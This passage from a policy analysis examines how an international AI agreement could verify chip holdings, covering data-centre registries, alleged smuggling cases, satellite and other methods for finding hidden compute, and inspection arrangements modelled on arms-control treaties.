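The registration duties that governments had adopted or proposed by late 2026 mostly concern electricity. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics office, proposed an annual survey of data centres on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would start in 2027 and cover about 1,400 sites, each with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. The notice does not specify whether answering would be compulsory. A law protects the confidentiality of the answers, so the EIA would publish only combined figures, and the government would probably need new legal authority to show individual returns to foreign inspectors.

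Grid regulators are building their own lists. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) describes a July plan by the grid operator PJM under which large users in 13 states could lose some of their power during shortages. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, a Taiwanese outlet, 2026) reports that federal regulators have since approved a proposal for utilities to list customers who draw 50 megawatts or more. It also reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring the EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular surveys.

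A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt can run about 800 chips and 50 megawatts about 40,000, before allowing for cooling. The EIA's survey, with its 1-megawatt threshold, would therefore cover fairly small AI sites, but the grid list, with its 50-megawatt threshold, could miss a site with 30,000 chips. An inspector couldn't use either one to track an individual chip.

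A bill in the House of Representatives would require operators to disclose who owns each data centre and how much energy and water it uses, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). Operators that failed to report or misled the government would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

The American rules that come closest to a chip registry apply to chips sold abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency, has records of how many chips companies have shipped and to whom. These records show cumulative shipments, not how many chips a buyer holds today. Only foreign data centres with special approval to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

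The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend checks to other exports. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version under which, within a year of enactment, exported chips would need some means of detecting diversion. Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site are one option. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so buyers could prepare for a visit. The bill was still pending in early December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures that lawmakers wanted in the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

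European Union rules adopted in 2024 under the Energy Efficiency Directive require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database. Since March 2022, China has required companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator. An inspector could use the European records to find large sites, but neither scheme tracks individual chips.

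### What smuggling cases show

The United States has strong reasons to know where its best chips go, but smugglers have allegedly moved large numbers of them without its knowledge. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with diverting servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations, which no court has yet tested. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their final user, and then had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly left in a few weeks of spring 2025.

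The manufacturer's own compliance team audited the buyer in August 2025. According to the indictment, the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. They later prepared some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

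Sales records would not have exposed this scheme, because the buyer did buy the servers. A count of boxes and stickers might also have missed it. Inspectors would have had to open the boxes and switch on the machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* draws a similar lesson and adds that inspectors should check the identity of their guides, since one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

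The owner field would have been unreliable too. In December 2026, prosecutors added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, who they say used his companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and from customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some of these customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand.

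Only discovered schemes reach court, so these cases cannot show what share of smuggled chips governments catch, but they do show how much private smugglers could allegedly achieve with rented warehouses and a hair dryer. A government that wanted to deceive inspectors could provide working decoys, genuine officials and consistent paperwork at every site.

### The case for registries

The same cases are also the best argument for national registries. American officials could not routinely inspect the Southeast Asian company, but its own government could have. If that government had kept a registry, it could have demanded a current inventory, arrived without notice and tested the machines. An honest government has powers over the companies on its territory that foreign inspectors will rarely get. National nuclear accounts serve the same domestic purpose.

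*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also favours a central registry, but one run by the United States for chips sold abroad, so that officials could compare reports from different companies and look for patterns of diversion. If many countries kept registries, officials would have reason to ask about a chip that left one without appearing in another, even if neither government had suspected anything. Smugglers would then have to deceive two authorities or find a country with no registry.

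Registries would also prepare states for an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes chip identifiers and a registry the first phase of its proposed treaty, before any international controls. A government that had run a registry for several years would have trained staff, working rules and companies used to reporting. It would also have old records, made before anyone knew which chips a treaty would restrict. If the government later decided to hide some of its chips, it would also have to alter those records and any copies that companies or foreign suppliers had kept.

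## Can anyone find chips that a government has not declared?

Old records and suppliers' ledgers may show that chips are missing from a registry, but someone still has to find them, which is the hardest test for all three arrangements. A registry omits undeclared chips, inspectors do not know which building to visit, and a hardware-enabled mechanism reports only on the chips that contain it.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

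Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that someone must be monitoring the chips wherever there are enough of them to break an agreement. They divide the work into keeping monitored chips compliant, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden capacity.

They expect current methods to be enough for monitored and newly made chips, because both have a drastic fallback. The operator of a monitored data centre can cut the power if inspectors cannot tell what it is computing. States can halt production if inspectors cannot follow new chips from the factory, since only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Hidden chips have no such fallback, because they have to be found before anyone can have them shut down.

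Several published plans give this problem little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans against a list of methods for finding hidden sites. Six include satellite surveillance and five include whistleblower protection, but two include none of the listed methods. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about new chips, but they assume that states carry out the controls properly, and they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

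### Tracing chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, and another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million or so belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

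A hidden cluster could be larger. The estimates come from *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. The dataset relies on chipmakers' revenue, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, so it shows who acquired chips, not where they are now. A chip with a known owner could still be in an undeclared building, particularly if the owner is helping the government cheat. The figures for China also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

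Tracing also helps Chinese inspectors more than American ones. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese inspectors would therefore know which companies to ask about most American chips. American inspectors would have only a national total for China, inferred from sales, and an estimate, with a very wide range, of what smugglers had added.

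Trade records can reveal some individual cases. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is more than a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough, because C4ADS documented individual cases while Epoch AI estimated a total, but it suggests that investigators using open records can prove only a small part of the smuggling.

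### What satellites can find

Satellites can search a country without its government's permission, which makes them well suited to catching a government that cheats. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Researchers can also use the cooling equipment to estimate the size of the site. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

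Researchers can do this for Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 MW of power for computing equipment. An inspector could compare such an estimate with China's declaration before visiting. But the researchers already knew where this site was, and finding an unknown one is harder.

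Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence on that task comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore does not show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the program starts to fail.

Cooling probably explains the difference. A 10 MW data centre may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or other large equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1 MW data centre has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one has no distinctive exterior feature.

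A search would also produce false alarms. If a program examined 200,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, analysts would have 2,000 ordinary buildings to rule out. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellite images can separate AI data centres from other kinds. For example, SatVu (2025), a satellite company, took a thermal image of a large data centre in Texas. The heat showed that the site was active, but it belonged to a bitcoin-mining company. Even an untrusted declaration is useful at this stage, because analysts can set aside the data centres it lists and concentrate on the others.

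Koopmanschap and Barten also report that analysts had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of frontier chips. That figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites in November 2025. Epoch AI has since expanded its list. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

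Neither percentage is a detection rate. Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. It concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Many of the missing chips may be in ordinary data centres that its researchers have not yet added. The increase is good evidence that a research group can locate much of the world's AI compute when the owners are not hiding it.

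### Electricity and access

Data centres draw a lot of power at a steady rate, while demand from most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. A utility could look for that steady pattern in its records. At 10 MW, the number of candidates would be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite one estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, although this is probably an undercount. Some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, and the American government has identified 137 such mines in the United States alone. At 0.1 MW, a data centre would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

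Another weakness of power records is that a suspected government can tell its utilities what to hand over, so outsiders who relied on those records would face the same problem as with national accounts. The main search methods differ in how much help they need from the suspected country.

| Method | Evidence of a data centre | Where it weakens | What searchers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Cooling equipment, generators, substation | Below about 10 MW | No permission |
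| Aircraft and drones | The same features in finer detail | Small sites without distinctive exteriors | Access to airspace |
| Electricity records | Large, steady demand | Small sites among many similar customers | Help from utilities |
| Trade and company records | Purchases, permits and shipments | Small sites with little public profile | Reliable documents |
| Human sources | First-hand knowledge | Sites with few staff | A safe way to report |

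### What a hidden site could do

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 would stay hidden if someone actively concealed them, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

They acknowledge that these estimates are uncertain. The 10,000 figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone. That analysis is enough to show that detection is possible at that scale, but it does not establish the smallest site that searchers could find. Intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in published research. The range for active concealment is even more uncertain because researchers have studied concealment less.

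The importance of a hidden site depends on what the agreement forbids. Many proposals set a limit in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Among the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the strictest limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest is 10²⁷. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If a hidden site achieved a fifth of that rate, the time it needed to reach a limit would be

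time in seconds = limit ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

| Training limit | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

An arms-control analysis in War on the Rocks examines whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, searchers would have years to find a site of 10,000 chips before it broke the agreement. With the 10²⁴ limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they would have three days. Crossing that limit would not necessarily be dangerous, since developers had already trained many models above it when the draft agreement appeared. But the draft would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 the size of a 10,000-chip site, and searchers could not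 enforce that rule from space.

### Why tracking production helps

If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow. Searchers then need to find only the chips that existed when the agreement began, and Koopmanschap and Barten think they would need to search only then. Suppose a government hides 200,000 H100-equivalents out of a world total of 20 million, or 1 per cent. If the monitored stock grows until the total reaches 80 million, the hidden share falls to 0.25 per cent. The government would fall further behind its rivals, but it could still do as much computing as before.

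A government could also prepare before it signed. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. According to a passage that a reader quotes beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This range is an 80 per cent confidence interval and assumes that both governments are competent. It would equal about 20,000 to 280,000 of the present stock of 20.2 million chips.

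*Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Analysts have already traced 78 per cent to companies, and the governments could find more partly because they would have access to chipmakers' customer records. The paper also calculates that a government using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It acknowledges that the group's members disagreed about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

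### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A hidden data centre needs people to build, supply and run it, and any of them might talk. Suppose each person who knows about a site has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If only 20 people know, the chance is about 10 per cent. It would be lower in both cases if the government had frightened everyone into silence, because their decisions would no longer be independent. A whistleblower law would give little protection to someone exposing the government that enforces it, so an agreement would need a reporting channel outside the country, and probably a promise of refuge.

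Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared chips without waiting for someone to come forward. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites, which may pick out buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. They also suggest the geophysical sensors that agencies already use to detect underground construction. How well these methods work on hidden AI sites is not public. In 2026, the American think tank IFP recommended that intelligence agencies develop and deploy their own means of monitoring AI compute, which implies that it considered their existing abilities inadequate.

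An agency may also be confident about a site but unwilling to reveal how it knows. Its own government might act on that confidence, but other countries would want evidence they could examine. Baker and colleagues recommend combining images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites, which would require a right to visit places the state had not declared. They would also have inspectors check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms. This is a sensible precaution, since Iraq located part of its secret nuclear programme near declared sites.

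### Combining the evidence

A government that hides a data centre has to escape every method of detection. Suppose satellite analysts have a 40 per cent chance of finding a site, intelligence agencies 50 per cent and investigators using trade records 30 per cent. If the three succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7) = 79 per cent

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also treats imagery as one independent layer among several. In practice, the failures would probably be correlated, because a government careful to avoid one kind of evidence would be careful with the others. Suppose that in a quarter of cases it hid the site so well that every method failed, while each method's overall success rate stayed the same. The combined chance of finding the site would fall to 68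 per cent. If the weaker methods succeeded only where the strongest one did, it would be 50 per cent, no better than using intelligence agencies alone.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has published reliable ones for a government that is actively hiding a data centre. Even an accurate figure would not be enough to predict whether the government would be deterred, since that also depends on what it hoped to gain and what would happen if others found the site.

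### When dangerous models need fewer chips

Searching will get harder as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose a forbidden model requires 100,000 H100-equivalents when an agreement begins, and the requirement halves every year. After four years it would be 6,250, below the size at which Clymer's program reliably found data centres. A government that had hidden 10,000 chips at the start could then build the model without acquiring any more.

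More efficient chips also make hidden computing capacity harder to find, because satellites and electricity records reveal a site's power and cooling, not its computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of power for computing equipment. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents, while one with the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site would hold fewer than 5,000. For now, hidden Chinese capacity would be easier to find if it used Huawei's chips than if it used Nvidia's latest.

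Finding hidden chips could eventually become impractical. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that monitoring declared chips does not become harder in the same way, because inspectors can monitor each one individually. *Introducing Plan A* argues that once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few such computers. It proposes treating verification as a way to gain a decade or two, and deciding in advance what the parties should achieve in that time.

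## Who could check a state other than the state itself?

Satellites and informants can lead outsiders to a suspicious building, but the outsiders still have to inspect it themselves or find an official they trust to do it. They could be an international agency, a rival government, a neighbour, or a panel of other countries' regulators. All of them need a record to check and some cooperation from the host. They differ mainly in who compiles the record and what the host can block.

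### An international body with its own inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty with a detailed design for such a body. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wrote it in 2025. Training runs between 10²² FLOP and the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre before they began. States would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into declared sites under continuous monitoring.

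An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body below it would set inspection methods and receive declarations.

Even with this new body, each state would compile its own record. It would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them and send the technical body a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Other parties could accompany domestic officials during the search and check their documents. The technical body would mostly coordinate, while the parties carried out inspections with their own staff and intelligence agencies. The technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it received, unfiltered, so that each could reach its own conclusions.

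According to the commentary, intelligence agencies can probably find the large data centres, but each government searches its own territory first because foreign inspectors lack the powers needed to find smaller ones. A government can order companies to report their chips, demand sales records, and run sting operations against smugglers. Even with these powers, smaller clusters take longer to find. The paper's timetable puts clusters above 10,000 under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text.

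By the definition used here, this design rests on national accounting for small clusters but not for large ones. Suppose a government left 250 clusters of 80 chips, or 20,000 chips in total, off its register. According to the commentary, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Training one model across 250 sites would be slow and awkward, and the treaty would ban research into better ways of doing it. But foreign inspectors would depend on the domestic search to find the clusters, and the commentary concedes that this may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines that search.

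The host could also block much of the checking. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. This would make the treaty easier to sign, but a government with a secret project would probably put it there. The Executive Council would have to agree by consensus to inspect a suspected undeclared site, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state would also have to approve the inspectors. A third country would have no veto, so the treaty would be much stronger against other countries than against the United States and China, the two that matter most.

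Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, would need a separate arrangement because many states do not recognise its government. The commentary suggests copying the approach used for nuclear safeguards, in which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement that also involves the United States.

### Rivals inspecting each other

The United States and the Soviet Union had no outside agency to check their Cold War arms control agreements. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under the treaty (the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty [INF Treaty]*), each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with map coordinates. The Americans listed 689 intermediate-range missiles and the Soviets 826.

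Inspectors checked the numbers by visiting the listed bases between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect. Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The visits covered only sites that were on the list or had once been on it.

The treaty dealt with unlisted sites by requiring intermediate-range missiles, until they were destroyed, to be either at a listed site or in transit between two listed sites for no more than 25 days. A satellite photograph of a missile anywhere else would be evidence of a violation, even if nobody knew how many missiles the other side had. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. At certain bases for longer-range mobile missiles, either government could ask the other to open the shelter roofs within six hours and leave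 the missiles in view until twelve hours after the request.

The draft AI treaty has a similar rule, under which any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared site would itself be a violation. But chips are harder to photograph than missiles, and opening the roof of a data centre would not reveal what the chips were computing.

The INF Treaty also let each side keep resident inspectors at the gate of a missile factory in the other's country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still making the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and both left the plant by rail in similar canisters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors could watch the exits around the clock and patrol the fence, but could not enter the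 plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and scan it with X-rays. The scan had to distinguish the SS-25's second stage, which was 3.07 metres long, from the SS-20's, which was 20 centimetres shorter. The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspectors could concentrate on vehicles large enough to carry a missile stage. At a chip factory, this method would let inspectors check the output without learning how the factory makes it. But a person can carry AI chips in a bag, so inspectors would have to search far more than the lorries.

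New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses* reports that the treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year and data exchanges twice a year. The governments also notified each other when the status of their weapons changed. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, so inspectors visited the bases to check.

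Both treaties started from declarations, but neither side had to trust the officials who compiled the other's. The Americans checked the Soviet list at the bases themselves. They did not audit a Soviet accounting authority or give it credit for good procedures.

### Neighbours and regional bodies

Under Euratom, founded in 1957 and now covering the 27 members of the European Union, the European Commission keeps the nuclear accounts rather than national governments. Nuclear operators report to the Commission, which employs its own inspectors. The treaty gives those inspectors access at all times to places, data and people. If someone refuses access, the Commission can seek an order from the European Court of Justice. It can also put a company that breaks the rules under outside administration for up to four months. The treaty exempts material meant for defence, so the inspectors do not track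 the plutonium in French warheads.

The Commission could keep a chip registry in the same way. A government that wanted to falsify it would have to deceive or recruit officials from other countries, which is harder than instructing its own. Outsiders might still see the members as one bloc. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom safeguards amounted to West European states inspecting themselves. A Chinese government would have similar doubts about a registry run by American allies, and no court has authority over both the United States and China.

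Argentina and Brazil offer a closer parallel because they were rivals. Both had developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, to run a common accounting system. National authorities keep the records and report to ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The inspectors know the technology and have a reason to be sceptical. The IAEA joined through a four-party agreement signed the same year.

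The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was easing before ABACC existed, so the agency should not be credited with ending it. Military rule had ended in both countries by 1985, and their presidents had already visited each other's nuclear sites. Arguments over access also continued after ABACC was founded. In 2004 Brazil insisted on hiding parts of its centrifuges at Resende from IAEA inspectors, citing industrial secrets, and the two sides took months to agree on how the IAEA could check the plant without a full view. AI companies would have similar reasons to limit what inspectors can see.

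### Reviewing the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for indirect verification. It proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, based on whether their regulators applied agreed minimum standards, and leave those regulators to deal with companies. Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

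Monitoring by a national regulator has advantages over sending foreign inspectors into laboratories. A state with leading AI companies could design its regulator to protect their secrets. The regulator could respond quickly to a violation, using powers it already had. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them instead of building their own regulator.

Trager and colleagues also address a familiar problem with treaties, that each government would rather leave the burden of punishing a violator to the others. They would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified partner could lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to coordinate with one another to avoid enforcing the rules.

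One proposed model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body whose members review one another. The country under review supplies most of the information, and the reviewers visit to question officials and banks. They can criticize even powerful members. In 2016 they gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying companies' real owners. In January 2021 Congress passed a law to fix this, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it.

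The reviewers could find that fault because a missing law is public. A regulator could have excellent rules and pass every review without ever hearing of a hidden data centre. Trager and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their scheme covers only civilian AI, which they define as everything except what is built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. This leaves out the projects that a rival would fear most, and they expect arms control in that area to be slower and harder.

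The threat of losing market access would also be weak against the largest countries. FATF put Iceland on its public list of countries with weak controls in 2019, but it has never listed the United States. Listing depends on a country's whole record, so this does not prove favouritism. Still, five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and many governments would hesitate to cut themselves off from it.

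Peer review looks most useful for the many countries where the likely problem is a careless regulator or a company that cheats without its government's knowledge. It could also show which national registries deserve some trust. It would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

### Inspections on demand

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in that member's territory, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-seat Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

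The draft AI treaty's commentary cites this procedure as its model, but the treaty reverses the default. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, while an AI inspection would go ahead only if the United States and China both agreed.

Once an inspection is approved, the draft gets inspectors into the site faster than the chemical convention does. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could watch it and search anyone leaving in the meantime. The chemical convention gives the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Even that delay may not matter much for hardware. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips come to more than 160 tonnes of equipment, which would be hard to remove while people watch the gate. The delay may matter more for the records of a training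 run, which can be deleted much faster than the hardware can be moved.

The convention also provides for managed access, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, and log off its computers. These concessions are sensible at a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but logging off the computers at a data centre could hide what the inspectors came to see. An AI treaty could not simply copy these rules. It would need a way to preserve the machines' records while keeping their contents private.

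No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2024, twenty-seven years after the convention took effect, although governments had publicly accused one another of violations. States may have held back because a request is an open accusation, may expose an intelligence source, and can lead the accused to make a request of its own. A request could also help clear a guilty state if it removed the evidence before inspectors arrived. Supporters can argue that the threat of inspection alone deters cheating, but the record fits equally well with states being afraid to use the procedure.

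The INF inspections avoided much of this awkwardness because each side had a yearly quota, so visits were routine and nobody had to justify one with an accusation. The draft AI treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each one requires credible information and the Council's approval. A better rule might give the United States and China a few visits a year to places of their choice, with no reason required. The host would have less cause to take offence, and the visiting side could look into a tip without revealing that it had one.

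### Permission in place of information

The host can block something under every one of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who compiles the record | What the host can still block |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI treaty | Each state, with foreigners watching | Visits to suspected sites, if it sits on the Council |
| INF and New START | Each government, for its rival | Entry to unlisted sites, or all inspection if it walks out |
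| Euratom | The European Commission | Access to defence material |
| ABACC | National authorities, through a joint agency | A full view of secret equipment |
| Peer review and certification | The domestic regulator | Anything its regulator does not see or report |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Each state, but inspectors can go beyond its declaration | Sensitive details, through managed access |

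This raises an objection to direct monitoring. Outsiders may gain little if they stop depending on what a state tells them but start depending on what it lets them see. The usual answer is that a refusal is visible, unlike a false account. Iraq's declarations before 1991 looked much like those of an honest state. By contrast, when North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, everyone knew it had something to explain.

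How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest governments refuse too. Suppose that 5 per cent of governments are cheating, that cheats refuse 80 per cent of requests, and that honest governments refuse 10 per cent because they have unrelated secrets. The chance that a government which refuses is cheating would be

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

If honest governments refused only 1 per cent of requests, the chance would be 81 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show a second benefit of managed access. Besides protecting the host's secrets, it takes away an honest government's reasons to refuse, so a refusal is stronger evidence of cheating.

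Real refusals have been less clear-cut than this. In early 1990 the Americans at Votkinsk declared their X-ray scanner ready, but the Soviets disagreed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a railcar carrying a missile came out on 1 March, and the Soviets would not let the inspectors scan it. It sat in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when plant officials took it away. Two more missiles left the plant unscanned that day, and the American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

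Soviet officials had complained about the storage of the scanner's data tapes, the operating procedures and X-ray safety. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* adds that they worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal its design. These concerns were reasonable, but a state trying to cheat could have raised the same ones. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that kept the scanner effective, and it was working by the end of March. The inspectors also checked without the scanner, by having the first missile's canister opened and measuring the other two railcars by hand.

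The end of New START was slower and had no clear starting date. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections* (2023). When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining about its own access to American sites, as the Arms Control Association reports. The American government declared Russia noncompliant in January 2023. In February, President Putin suspended Russia's participation and set conditions for resuming it, including an end to American support for Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so it went without them for almost six of its fifteen years.

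The Americans could still partly monitor Russia's arsenal after losing access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that they detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's limits, but for three years running could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit. They suspected a small excess during parts of 2024. That judgement came from satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. If inspectors lost access to a data centre, outsiders would probably be in a similar position. They would still see the building and its cooling towers, but could not tell whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one.

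New START also shows that direct monitoring needs information from the host state as well as its permission. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) calls the missing notifications a principal means of learning which weapons Russia had eliminated or converted. Inspectors can check a host's list without trusting it, but they have less to check if the host stops supplying it.

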